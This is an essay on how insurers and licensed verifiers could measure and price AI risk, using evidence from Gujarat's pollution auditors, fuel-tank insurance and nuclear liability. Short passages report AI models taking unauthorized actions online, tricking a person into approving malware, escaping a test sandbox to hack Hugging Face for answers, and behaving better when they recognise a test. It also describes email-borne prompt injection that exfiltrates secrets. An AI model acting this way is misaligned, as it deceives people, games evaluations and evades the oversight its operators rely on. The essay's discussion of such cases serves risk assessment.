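| Average loss | A typical loss is moderate | Fines, misinformation and copyright claims can be very expensive |
| Frequency | Losses are common enough to predict | There are few records so far, but there should be enough in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | The insurer knows nearly as much as the customer | Insurers struggle to check AI systems and how customers manage them |
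| Premium | It covers the claims and customers can afford it | Uncertainty raises prices, which hurts small companies most |
| Coverage limit | Customers can buy enough cover | Insurers hesitate to offer large amounts |
| Public policy | Society accepts the insurance | Some AI content is harmful or biased |
| Legality | The law is clear about what insurers may cover | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

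The association rated each criterion on a three-step scale, and all the worst ratings went to criteria among the first five, which concern whether insurers can calculate the claims. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, the association's own summary, single out maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. The Geneva Association (2026) named the same three when it republished the summary in June 2026. (CSIS lists these three in one part of its account, but in another it replaces average loss with frequency.)

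The association calls its ratings subjective and offers them as a basis for discussion. That is sensible, because a risk that fails a criterion can still be insurable. If the possible loss is enormous, for example, an insurer can cap its payout on each policy at $25 million. The cap limits the insurer's loss from a disaster at one customer, although the customer or its victims must bear the rest. But if 1,000 customers have these policies and rely on the same faulty model, the insurer could still owe $25 billion.

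The association thinks older AI systems, which do one narrow job such as classifying data, meet the criteria fairly well because their risks are easier to predict and count. This helps explain why Munich Re could sell performance guarantees years before anyone sold insurance for chatbots.

The association also surveyed 600 businesses in six countries. The companies most interested in insurance were those that used generative AI heavily or had suffered severe failures, which Jia and colleagues see as a hint of adverse selection. But heavy users have more to insure, and an insurer can ask how much a company uses AI and charge accordingly. Adverse selection is a problem only when customers know something about their own risk that the insurer can't find out.

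### What insurers know about AI losses

In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's market, asked its members about 65 ways in which AI might cause a claim. It received 144 responses, nearly all from underwriters, the people who decide which risks to insure. Many respondents found the questions hard to answer, because insurers collect little information about how customers use AI and have few claims to learn from. The association says most of the answers are opinions rather than data.

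It published results for only four scenarios, each with 6 to 19 responses. The underwriters were only modestly worried. Their biggest concern was that AI would give bad advice to the client of a lawyer, accountant or other professional. In that scenario, 58 percent thought a loss might use up the whole policy limit, which is only 11 people if 19 answered.

In the same scenario, 89 percent of underwriters thought customers managed the risk adequately, yet 33 percent said they didn't know whether customers tested their AI systems properly. At least a fifth must therefore have thought the risk was adequately managed without knowing whether the systems were properly tested.

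Regulators don't have much better information. *GIMAR 2025 Section 3.3* (IAIS, 2025), a report by the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, found that supervisors lacked detailed information on uses of AI. Supervisors who didn't answer its questions mostly cited a lack of data.

The public AI losses and claims that CSIS lists range from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The list also includes the $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to an AI-generated fake of its executives, and a $110 million defamation claim against Google over AI summaries.

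When losses vary this widely, their average is almost meaningless. Suppose an insurer has paid 999 claims of $1,000 each. If the next claim is for $1.5 billion, the average jumps from $1,000 to about $1.5 million. Until a very large loss happens, the insurer can't tell from its own records how much to charge for covering one. A policy limit makes pricing easier. With a limit of $25 million, the same claim would raise the average to only about $26,000.

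The range also looks wider than it should because CSIS groups very different losses together, describing all four cases as results of AI confidently producing false content. But criminals made the Arup fake on purpose, Anthropic's settlement was about copyright, and Google may never have to pay the $110 million. An insurer that covers only bad advice from customer service chatbots faces a much narrower range and can ignore the copyright settlement when setting its price.

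Incident counts have a different problem, because insurers can't estimate risk from them without also knowing how often people use AI. CSIS cites the Stanford AI Index, which tracked 362 AI incidents in 2025, 55 percent more than in 2024. If companies used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, the number of incidents per use would have fallen by more than a fifth.

### How insurers have priced rare disasters

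Trout is more optimistic, because insurers have successfully priced other risks for which they had few records, such as cyberattacks. In 2017 two major attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $3 billion. But American cyber insurers paid out 32 percent of that year's premiums in claims, below the 40 to 60 percent that Trout gives as a typical target.

In Trout's view, insurers do well when they know a danger exists, even if they are unsure how likely it is. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19. Business-interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily. Before the September 11 attacks in 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. Afterwards, the price per dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

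These examples suggest that insurers could estimate their total AI claims reasonably well, at least for dangers they have thought of, but they don't show that insurers can estimate the total harm. Cyber insurers made money partly because they excluded or limited the worst losses, as Trout acknowledges. An insurer that pays at most $25 million per customer doesn't need to know whether a disaster would cost $1 billion or $100 billion.

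Trout also cites a 1981 study that used American nuclear insurers' premiums to infer how often they expected serious damage to a reactor's core. The answer was about once in 400 reactor-years, where one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year. The latest government-commissioned study at the time, from 1975, had put the figure at once in 20,000. According to Trout, a 1992 analysis of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

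The insurers' figure was 50 times as high as the government's, but it doesn't show impressive foresight, because the 1981 study came two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. American commercial reactors had by then run for only a few hundred reactor-years in total, and dividing one meltdown by that total would have given a similar answer.

A premium covers the insurer's costs, profit and uncertainty as well as expected claims. Suppose an insurer charges $250,000 a year for $100 million of cover. If the whole premium is for expected claims, the insurer is assuming a 1 in 400 chance of having to pay in full. If only a fifth is for claims, the insurer's estimate is 1 in 2,000. That would still be ten times the government's figure, so the insurers may well have judged the risk better than the government did, but by less than the comparison suggests.

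American commercial reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown, while the estimated rate of one per 400 reactor-years would have produced about ten. The estimate may have been right for the reactors of 1981, which operators and regulators later made safer. But in that case it was badly wrong for the next generation of reactors, and AI changes much faster than reactors do.

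Nuclear insurance offers better evidence that insurers can rank companies. Trout reports that the ratings American Nuclear Insurers gives plants after its inspections correlate with the federal regulator's reports and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. This shows that three groups of inspectors can broadly agree on which plants are riskier, at least when the plants are similar and the inspectors can go inside. Meltdowns are too rare to check whether the ratings predict them.

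### What AI tests can show

Testing how often a running AI system fails under attack is cheap. Suppose one company's customer service agent reveals private data in 1 percent of attacks and another's does so in 0.5 percent. Testers would need about 4,700 attacks on each agent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At 10 cents an attack, the whole test would cost less than $1,000. Insurance claims accumulate much more slowly. If careless companies had a 1 percent chance of a claim each year and careful ones 0.5 percent, an insurer relying on claims would need a year of records from about 4,700 companies of each kind, or ten years from 470 of each, to have the same chance of telling the two groups apart.

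Tests are also good at showing that something dangerous can happen, because one dangerous run is enough to show that the safeguards can fail. According to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. In one run, a model invented identities to trick a person into approving a software update that contained hidden malware.

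It takes far more runs to show that a system is safe. If none of the 122 runs had gone wrong, the true failure rate could still have been 2 percent. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a verifier needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. A verifier can afford that many runs for a chatbot that answers questions about train tickets, but they would not be enough for a system that could kill thousands of people in a single failure.

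Some dangers can be identified from a system's design, without testing. Leung and colleagues discuss one that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", in which an AI system can read private data, receives content from untrusted sources and can send information outside the company. An attacker can hide instructions in an email that make such a system send out its owner's secrets. An insurer can check whether a customer's system has all three features and refuse cover until the customer removes one. Leung and colleagues think companies should fix this problem before anyone insures against it.

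### Why a good score may not mean fewer claims

The calculation about 30,000 runs assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose an AI agent fails in 0.1 percent of ordinary requests and 20 percent of attacks. If 1 percent of the test requests are attacks, the agent will fail in about 0.3 percent of the tests. If a company then puts it on a public website where 10 percent of requests are attacks, it will fail about 2.1 percent of the time, or seven times as often. Running more of the same tests wouldn't reveal the higher rate.

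A failure rate also leaves out the cost of each failure. An agent that approves invoices may make the same number of mistakes at two companies but cost one of them far more, because it can approve payments of $50,000 there and only $500 at the other. Only the company using the agent knows how large a payment the agent can approve and whether a person checks its decisions. Insurance Thought Leadership points out that the outside scans cyber insurers use can't reveal what authority an AI agent has.

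To turn a test score into a premium, an insurer has to know how the score relates to the number of claims, what those claims will cost, and how many customers might claim at once. Joerg Proeve, the insurance consultant who wrote the Insurance Thought Leadership article, hasn't seen anyone demonstrate this publicly. Proeve quotes a June 2026 report in which the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that current AI evaluations "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose."

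An AI model can also score well on a test by cheating. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 began as a test of its models' hacking skills in a sealed environment. According to CSIS, the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. If they had found them, their score would have overstated how well they could solve the test's problems, and it would not have reflected the most alarming fact, that they could escape.

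A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Developers have seen models write during a safety test that they seemed to be in one. Suppose a model recognizes 90 percent of its tests and always behaves well in those, but otherwise helps with one dangerous request in ten. Testers will measure a failure rate of 1 percent, but the rate in ordinary use will be 10 percent. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but they can't be sure how many the model still recognizes.

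Rapid change makes insurers' claims records outdated faster than their tests, because testers can run an automated test on a new model the day it comes out. But the surrounding risks change too. CSIS reports that Gallagher Re found attackers took more than two years on average to exploit a newly disclosed software flaw in 2018 and about 10 hours in 2026. An insurer's discount for installing security updates monthly would now reward a precaution that comes too late.

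Insurers can't test a model they aren't allowed to use. Anthropic gives only vetted organizations access to Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws. Gallagher Re concluded that such restrictions leave insurers unable to evaluate the most advanced models, and that public benchmarks don't help because the best models have nearly reached the maximum score. Wider access would make Mythos easier to insure but also easier to misuse. A better solution is for developers to let a few trusted testers examine such models and give insurers the results.

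These problems look manageable for everyday errors. An insurer can test a chatbot on its customer's real conversations, limit what the chatbot may do, repeat the tests after each update, and compare the results with claims. It can't make that last comparison for catastrophes. A test may show that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, but not how many people will try or whether any of them will succeed.

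### Laws that would produce better evidence

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report from the AI governance research center GovAI, argues that insurers could offer billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030, but only if the industry works together in areas such as incident records, standards and monitoring. AIUC, which sells AI insurance, wrote the report with other insurers, brokers and researchers, including some from Anthropic and OpenAI. The report takes the Closed Claims Project as one of its models. In that project, American anesthesiologists studied old malpractice claims to learn why patients had been harmed.

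Like CSIS, the report recommends a voluntary database of AI incidents modeled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send it tens of thousands of reports of near misses each year. NASA removes their names, and reporting gives them limited protection from punishment, so they have a reason to admit mistakes that nobody else noticed. CSIS proposes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology run the AI version.

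The database wouldn't help insurers choose between customers, because the reports would be anonymous. Insurers also couldn't use a count of incidents to work out how often AI fails unless companies also reported how much they use it. A large company with careful staff might send in 50 reports, while a careless one sends in none.

CSIS suggests protecting companies that report incidents, but whether this is a good idea depends on the protection. Keeping a report out of court makes it harder for victims to sue, but companies wouldn't write some of these reports without that promise. Excusing a company from paying for the harm it reported would remove its reason to prevent the harm. CSIS also argues that AI reports need less secrecy than reports of software flaws, since criminals can't do much with the news that a chatbot invented a medical code. That is true of invented facts, but a report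 that explained how to bypass a model's safeguards would be very useful to criminals.

Companies are unlikely to volunteer their worst incidents, so some reporting has to be compulsory. Under an Illinois law signed in July 2026, developers of the most advanced AI must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Officials can then warn others who use the same model, although attackers who need only 10 hours may strike before the warning arrives. The law won't help insurers much with ordinary claims, because it covers few developers and only serious incidents. For those claims, data on the hundreds of small billing errors a hospital's AI system might make would be more useful. CSIS would also require reports of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure.

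Developers could also publish how much people use each model, when the model changes, and how it performs on standard tests. This would help insurers estimate total claims and notice when their old data no longer apply. To rank the companies that use these models, insurers need to know which model each company uses, what the model may do without a person's approval, and what has already gone wrong. Companies can give this information to their insurers privately.

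Customers may not want to share information about their risks, because the insurer could use it to reject a claim. Proeve adds that insurers also have a reason not to look, since an insurer that discovers a weakness in a customer's network and doesn't act on it may be sued. Both sides may therefore prefer a vague questionnaire. A law could address this by requiring customers to answer certain questions truthfully and protecting insurers from being sued just because they carried out an inspection.

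Shared standards would at least make the answers comparable. AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents, involves thousands of simulated attacks and, according to CSIS, outside evaluations every quarter. Frequent tests make sense for products that change quickly. But AIUC both certifies and insures AI agents, as Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, so it would profit from a standard that many companies could pass. The insurer Beazley backs AIUC's policies, so it would presumably bear much of the loss from a bad certificate.

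The important test of a standard, whoever writes it, is whether certified companies have fewer claims. If certification cuts the yearly chance of a claim from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, a comparison of 500 certified companies with 500 others would need more than nine years to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If insurers pooled their records and could compare 5,000 of each, it would take about a year. This is a strong reason to make insurers share data on certificates and claims, even though each would rather keep its own data secret. It is also a reason for governments not to require AIUC-1 or any other standard too soon, since companies might spend years improving their scores without reducing claims.

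Governments could also make insurers state whether each policy covers AI. In July 2019, Lloyd's told its insurers to state clearly whether their policies covered or excluded cyber losses, and it phased in the rule from January 2020. CSIS recommends a similar deadline for AI.

Such a rule makes other measurements possible, though it doesn't measure danger itself. An insurer that promises to cover AI losses has to consider how many it might face, and has a reason to record which claims involved AI. Customers would also learn whether they are covered. In the Geneva Association's survey, more than 60 percent of medium-sized and large companies believed they already had insurance for generative AI, and many of them may be wrong. Some insurers would respond by excluding AI, as some did with cyber risk, but their customers would then know to look for other cover or use AI less.

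### What good data would not fix

Even with good data, a developer might not have to pay for harm to strangers, or have the money to do so, and people would still have to decide how much danger is acceptable. Insurers that know the odds can also still suffer enormous losses. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance a year of making a $10 million claim. It expects ten claims a year, costing $100 million. If the customers' failures are independent, it should receive more than 20 claims less than once in 500 years, so $200 million will nearly always cover a year's claims.

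If all the customers use the same AI model, they could all claim at the same time. In an extreme case, nobody claims in 99 years out of 100, and everybody claims in the other year. The insurer still expects to pay an average of $100 million a year, but even if everyone knows these odds exactly, it needs $10 billion ready for the bad year. The insurer might learn from an incident database that its customers share this weakness, and a certifier might persuade some of them to switch to another model. For those that don't, the insurer has to find enough money to cover the bad year, limit how much it will pay, or refuse to cover them.

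## Are private checkers strict with the firms that pay them?

Even a checker that measures a risk correctly must often report it to the company paying for the check. Weil considers this conflict of interest the main flaw in the plans for licensed verifiers. Under most of these plans, developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. A verifier would have a reason to be lenient if it wanted repeat business, and developers seeking a pass could look for the most lenient one.

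Weil cites credit rating agencies as a precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that wanted to sell mortgage-backed bonds paid an agency to rate their safety. If the agency seemed likely to give a poor rating, the bank could go to another agency.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that suggest money affected credit ratings. One examined a single agency, where the team that monitored bundles of debt judged them more accurately than the more business-minded team that rated them. The gap between the two teams' judgments helped predict which ratings the agency would later cut. The other study compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and one by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business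 at stake.

A developer that can shop around for a verifier can get a dangerous model passed even if every verifier is honest. Suppose each of five verifiers has a 20 percent chance of missing the problem. A developer assigned one verifier has a 20 percent chance of a pass. If it can try all five and publish only the best result, its chance rises to 67 percent, assuming the verifiers' mistakes are independent.

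Weil argues persuasively that Underwriters Laboratories is a poor guide to how strict private verifiers would be with AI developers. Supporters of private verifiers often cite it because manufacturers pay it and people still trust it. But people who buy toasters could be electrocuted by them, so they want the tests to be strict, and manufacturers pay for strict ones. Much of the danger from advanced AI falls on people who aren't customers, so a developer loses few sales if its verifier ignores that danger.

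### Licenses and bans on financial ties

In a CSIS report funded by Fathom, which promotes IVOs, Gregory Allen calls Weil's criticism the one serious published objection to IVOs. He accepts that the danger is real but argues that the new laws deal with it. Rating agencies were "supervised by no one," whereas an IVO needs a public license that it can lose. Connecticut and Ohio would also stop an IVO's staff from working for the companies they verify or owning shares in them.

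Allen overstates the contrast. A 2006 law gave the US Securities and Exchange Commission the power to register and inspect rating agencies, though not to tell them how to rate. The law came too late to be a fair test of supervision, but it shows that a regulator can license a checker without being able to judge its work.

The ban on shares and jobs is sensible, but it doesn't address Weil's point about fees, because a verifier that owns no shares in a developer still wants next year's contract. Allen adds that under Ohio's bill, a developer loses its legal protection if it obtained its pass by misrepresentation. That rule doesn't cover a verifier that knows the facts and chooses to be lenient.

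Weil also doubts that officials could police the verifiers. To catch a lenient one, they would have to question its technical judgments and resist pressure from powerful companies. A government that could reliably do both would have much less need for private verifiers.

Weil's dilemma is slightly oversimplified, because checking a sample of somebody's work takes fewer experts than doing all of it. An experiment in India tested roughly this idea.

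### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many factories with high potential for pollution to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and sends a report to the state regulator. The auditors already worked under rules much like those Allen relies on. The regulator had to recertify them every two years and could strike them off for false reports. An audit firm could check the same factory for at most three years in a row.

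The system still worked badly. Factories that reported paying for an audit paid about $480 on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost around $800. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories. The regulator approved the design and joined the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. About half the factories kept the old arrangement. For the others, the experiment changed four things:

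1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate earned $700.

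Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also repeated measurements at some factories under the old system. The auditors there had reported about 85 percent of readings as within the legal limit, but the colleges found that only 56 percent were. The auditors also chose false readings that a regulator was unlikely to question. For soot and dust from boilers, 73 percent of their readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the repeat measurements.

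Under the new system, the gap between the auditors' figure and the true one shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the improvement.

Six months after the last audits, factories in the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they had good reasons to think those readings were real.

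Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator rarely did much to a factory slightly over the limit, but it threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 percent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore changed behavior only where a factory had reason to fear punishment.

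This is a problem for the FRONTIER Act, which doesn't fine developers that reply to their verifier's advice but don't follow it. Even a perfectly honest verifier might achieve little unless developers feared some other consequence of ignoring its advice.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them, but two results offer clues. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. And auditors whose work had recently been rechecked became more accurate even at factories under the old system, perhaps because they realized that somebody might check there too.

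Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other, which seems right. If a factory can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency helps the auditor win business, even with some rechecking. If nobody rechecks, an auditor can keep the higher fee and invent the numbers, or take a bribe. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, even an auditor assigned at random has a financial reason not to measure.

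The study lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. It is still much better evidence than the analogies with rating agencies and Underwriters Laboratories, and it counts somewhat against both sides. Auditors in Gujarat lied even though Allen's safeguards were largely in place. But Weil's claim that only a checker with money at risk will be strict also looks too strong, because most of the false reporting stopped without the auditors ever having to pay for pollution they missed.

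### Whether insurers are stricter

Weil would replace the verifier with an insurer, which has to pay if it overlooks a danger. For example, an insurer might write the $30 billion policy for a developer with a 1 percent annual chance of catastrophe and miss a flaw that doubles this chance. The mistake would cost the insurer an expected $300 million a year, whereas a verifier that missed the same flaw would risk its license and its reputation.

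But the developer also chooses and pays its insurer. Trout, who favors insurance, notes that critics have documented insurers underpricing risk to win customers and encouraging box-ticking. An underpriced policy for a rare disaster looks like a success most of the time. If the true chance of a claim is 2 percent a year, a manager who charges half the right price for five years has a 90 percent chance of seeing no claims. And an insurer with only $3 billion to pay claims loses an expected $30 million a year by missing the flaw, instead of $300 million.

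The best evidence that insurers can be strict remains the study of underground fuel tanks by Yin and colleagues, which compares Michigan with Illinois and Indiana. By the mid-1990s, the state funds that paid for leaks had run out of money in Michigan and Illinois, while Indiana's stayed solvent. Illinois raised its gasoline tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance.

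| State | Leaks a year per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Leaks a year per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61 percent |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46 percent |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49 percent |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to replace or upgrade old tanks by the end of 1998. They fell by 3.95 per 100 sites in Michigan and 2.42 in Illinois, and the estimate of more than 3,000 leaks prevented comes from the difference.

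That comparison may overstate the effect of private insurance, because Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks and so had more room to improve. If Michigan's leak rate had instead fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have ended at about 3.5 per 100 sites. On that basis, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is still a large effect for a change in who sold the insurance.

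Private insurers reduced leaks mainly through prices. One charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, and another refused to cover some old steel systems. The state funds typically charged about $100 per tank, whatever its condition. Gas stations closed at about the same rate in both states, but those that closed in Michigan had leaked more. About half of Michigan's extra reduction in leaks came from these closures, and the other half came from stations that stayed open.

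The state funds weaken Weil's argument in one respect. They too had to pay for every leak, and they lost so much that two of them became insolvent, yet they remained lenient. Owners were supposed to meet federal technical standards to be covered, but an official at the Environmental Protection Agency told Yin and colleagues that administrators were reluctant to withhold payment because owners and state legislators treated the money as an entitlement. Taxpayers bore the losses, so administrators did not have to charge more for rusty tanks. Having to pay for mistakes therefore makes an insurer strict only if the people who bear the loss can respond to it.

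The study compared two kinds of insurance, one priced by risk and one not. It supports the claim that risk-based prices prevent accidents. It doesn't support Weil's further claim that insurers would judge AI developers more strictly than IVOs would, because it didn't compare insurers with paid verifiers.

Workers' compensation is weaker evidence, though it is relevant because the injured workers were not the insurer's customers. The fall in American work injuries that Trout cites happened during the Depression and a world war, both of which changed how dangerous work was. The tank study could use Illinois to estimate what would have happened anyway, but there is no similar comparison for a national trend.

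Cyber insurers pay claims when they misjudge a risk, but brokers and customers still persuaded them to keep their checks quick. So an insurer probably has better reasons to be strict than a verifier the developer pays, but only if it can pay the loss, can assess the risk, and won't lose the customer to a less demanding rival.

### Who chooses, who pays and who rechecks

The examples differ in who selects the checker, who pays it, who rechecks its work, and what a wrong verdict costs it.

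| Arrangement | Who selects the checker | Who pays | Who rechecks | Cost of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | Hardly anyone | Loss of certification, in theory |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Independent colleges | Lower pay in the second year, perhaps loss of future work |
| Most IVO plans | The developer | The developer | The licensing office, if it has the expertise | Possible loss of the license |
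| Compulsory insurance | The developer | The developer, through its premium | Nobody, until there is a claim | Claims, up to what the insurer can pay |

Most IVO plans look more like the old system in Gujarat than the new one. Whether licensing alone keeps verifiers honest depends on how likely false reports are to be discovered.

Suppose a verifier makes a profit of $2 million a year from a developer that will leave if it gets a bad report. If the verifier is caught giving a false report, it loses its license, which is worth $20 million in future profits. If only an accident could expose the false report, and the chance of one is 1 percent, the expected cost of leniency is $200,000, so leniency is more profitable than honesty. If officials recheck one report in five and always recognize a false one, the expected cost rises to $4 million, and the verifier does better to be honest. But if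 they recognize only a third of the false reports they recheck, the expected cost falls to about $1.3 million, and leniency is again more profitable.

Lawmakers could keep private verifiers but change who selects and pays them. The FRONTIER Act, for example, could be amended so that developers pay a fee to the office that licenses verifiers, and the office assigns a verifier to each developer. As the bill stands, a developer can't get a finished report softened before officials see it, but can hire a verifier who is likely to write a mild one.

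Random assignment would be harder for AI than in Gujarat, where 34 audit firms worked in the second year. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* that only a few hundred people at specialized nonprofits and government institutes work full-time on testing the most advanced AI for safety. A lottery could also easily send the wrong group, since Apollo Research mainly looks for deception and SecureBio studies biological risks. It might be better to choose at random among the groups qualified for each subject. Assignments could last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest when an auditor needs a long time to learn how a client works.

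A verifier that charges a developer less than the tests cost to run is probably not doing all of them. An office that collected the fees could easily spot this, as the regulator in Gujarat might have done.

Developers can withhold access as well as money. Brundage and colleagues point out that today's evaluators need developers' permission to see future models, so even a nonprofit that takes no fees may soften its conclusions to keep its access. Central payment wouldn't fix that, but a legal right of access would, and the FRONTIER Act would give one to licensed verifiers.

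The insurer could also hire the verifier, as Weil suggests. Allen thinks insurers and verifiers can work together, since an insurer that relies on an IVO's report still has its own money at stake. An insurer that chooses the verifier wants to hear about problems before it sets the price. If the developer chooses the verifier instead and hands over a certificate, the insurer needs to know which verifiers are lenient and be free to reject their certificates. A law that forced insurers to accept every licensed verifier's certificate would remove much of the benefit.

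Compulsory insurance would also need rules to stop developers from shopping for a lenient insurer. Minimum capital requirements would keep out insurers that could never pay claims, and the disclosure duties that Weil proposes would make lenient insurers easier to spot. A single mutual insurer, as Trout proposes, would end the shopping, but developers would elect the board of the body that checks them.

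Brundage and colleagues, who include Weil, Trout and someone from Fathom, think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they don't recommend any single model because there is so little evidence. That caution seems reasonable about the details, but it is a weaker reason to keep letting developers choose and pay their auditors, since the best experiment on the subject found that this arrangement produced false reports on a large scale.

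### When a wrong verdict stays hidden

Rechecking worked in Gujarat because each measurement had a right answer that someone else could find quickly. The colleges used the same equipment as the auditors at the same chimneys and pipes, and made half of the repeat measurements within about ten days.

Fuel leaks were also likely to be discovered. Michigan and Illinois inspected between 30 and 40 percent of their sites each year, buyers tested the soil before they bought a gas station, and an owner who hid a leak faced a fine of $11,000 a day. Cleanup costs were also manageable. A typical leak cost $125,000 to clean up, and the law required cover of at least $1 million, so an insurer that misjudged a tank typically paid the full cost of the cleanup.

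Some AI verdicts are also easy to recheck. If a verifier reports that a customer service agent reveals private data in 0.5 percent of attacks, a second team can repeat the attacks the same week. Such repeat tests would soon expose a dishonest or lazy verifier, so the lessons from Gujarat should apply fairly well.

Errors in other verdicts may go unnoticed for years. A verifier might conclude that a model wouldn't help anyone build a biological weapon, or wouldn't deceive its developer if it had the chance. A second verifier that ran the same tests would get the same answer, even if the tests were bad. By the time an accident proved them both wrong, the model might be out of use and the people who approved it might have left. An insurer can likewise collect premiums for years before it learns that it made a mistake.

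Verifiers would also write too few reports to build up a track record. The pay formula in Gujarat compared auditors using a large number of readings. If five AI developers each get a report every six months, there would be only ten reports a year, and most verifiers would write only a few of them. Officials would learn more by rechecking the individual tests behind each report.

One way around this is to give verifiers problems whose answers somebody already knows. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. That would have been awkward in a factory, but developers can copy an AI model and alter the copy without touching the original. A licensing office could have a developer train a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to lie about one subject, into ten copies of a model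 and mix them with ordinary copies. If one verifier finds eight of the flawed copies and another finds three, officials learn which verifier is better without waiting for a disaster.

A test that plants flaws for a verifier to find measures skill more than honesty, because a verifier that suspects a test will try harder than it does for a paying customer. It also covers only flaws that someone has thought of and knows how to create, which may exclude the most dangerous ones.

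## Who pays for losses too large for private insurers?

If 1,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance of losing $10 million in a year, their combined losses average $100 million a year, whether or not their failures are connected. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation of that total is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $10 million, or about $31 million. If one flaw in a shared AI model causes all the losses, the companies have a 1 percent chance of losing $10 billion at once, and the standard deviation is about $1 billion.

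This makes the insurance far more expensive. An insurer has to keep money ready for a bad year, and the investors who provide it want a return. If they want 8 percent a year, the $200 million needed for independent losses costs $16 million, and the insurer can charge each customer about $116,000. The $10 billion needed for the shared flaw costs $800 million, so each customer would have to pay about $900,000 for a policy that pays out an average of $100,000. Few companies would buy it, even if everyone agreed on the odds.

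Adding customers doesn't help the insurer, because every policy that depends on the same model adds to the losses in a bad year. According to AIUC's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three companies provide the models behind more than 80 percent of AI deployments. If the 1,000 customers were spread evenly over three models, a flaw in one would cost about $3.3 billion instead of $10 billion. But an attack that worked on all three would still cost the full $10 billion.

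Insurers may also react to a disaster by withdrawing, which spreads the economic damage. By AIUC's figures, the September 11 attacks destroyed lives and property worth about $56 billion in today's money, but the total cost to the economy was about $150 billion. Fear explains most of the difference, but insurers also began to exclude terrorism, so airlines and builders could no longer get the cover their lenders required. Planes stayed on the ground and large construction projects stopped until the government intervened.

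### How the nuclear industry shares its losses

In the 1950s, American insurers wouldn't cover nuclear power plants at any price the electric utilities could pay. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. According to Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) in *The Price-Anderson Act*, the law aimed both to make sure there was money for the public after an accident and to stop the fear of enormous claims from keeping private companies out of the industry.

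According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), current law makes the owner of a reactor bear all the liability for radioactive harm to the public. After a severe release, the owner must give up most of its legal defenses. The owner must also buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. The average premium for a site with one reactor is $1.1 million a year, or about 0.2 percent of the sum insured, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

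If an accident costs more than $500 million, the owners of all the large reactors in the country share the excess. Each pays up to $158 million per reactor, and a court can add a 5 percent surcharge. With the surcharge, the 95 reactors can raise about $15.8 billion, so victims could receive up to $16.3 billion. The owners don't set this money aside in advance, and they can't be made to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so victims of a very large accident might wait over six years for all of it.

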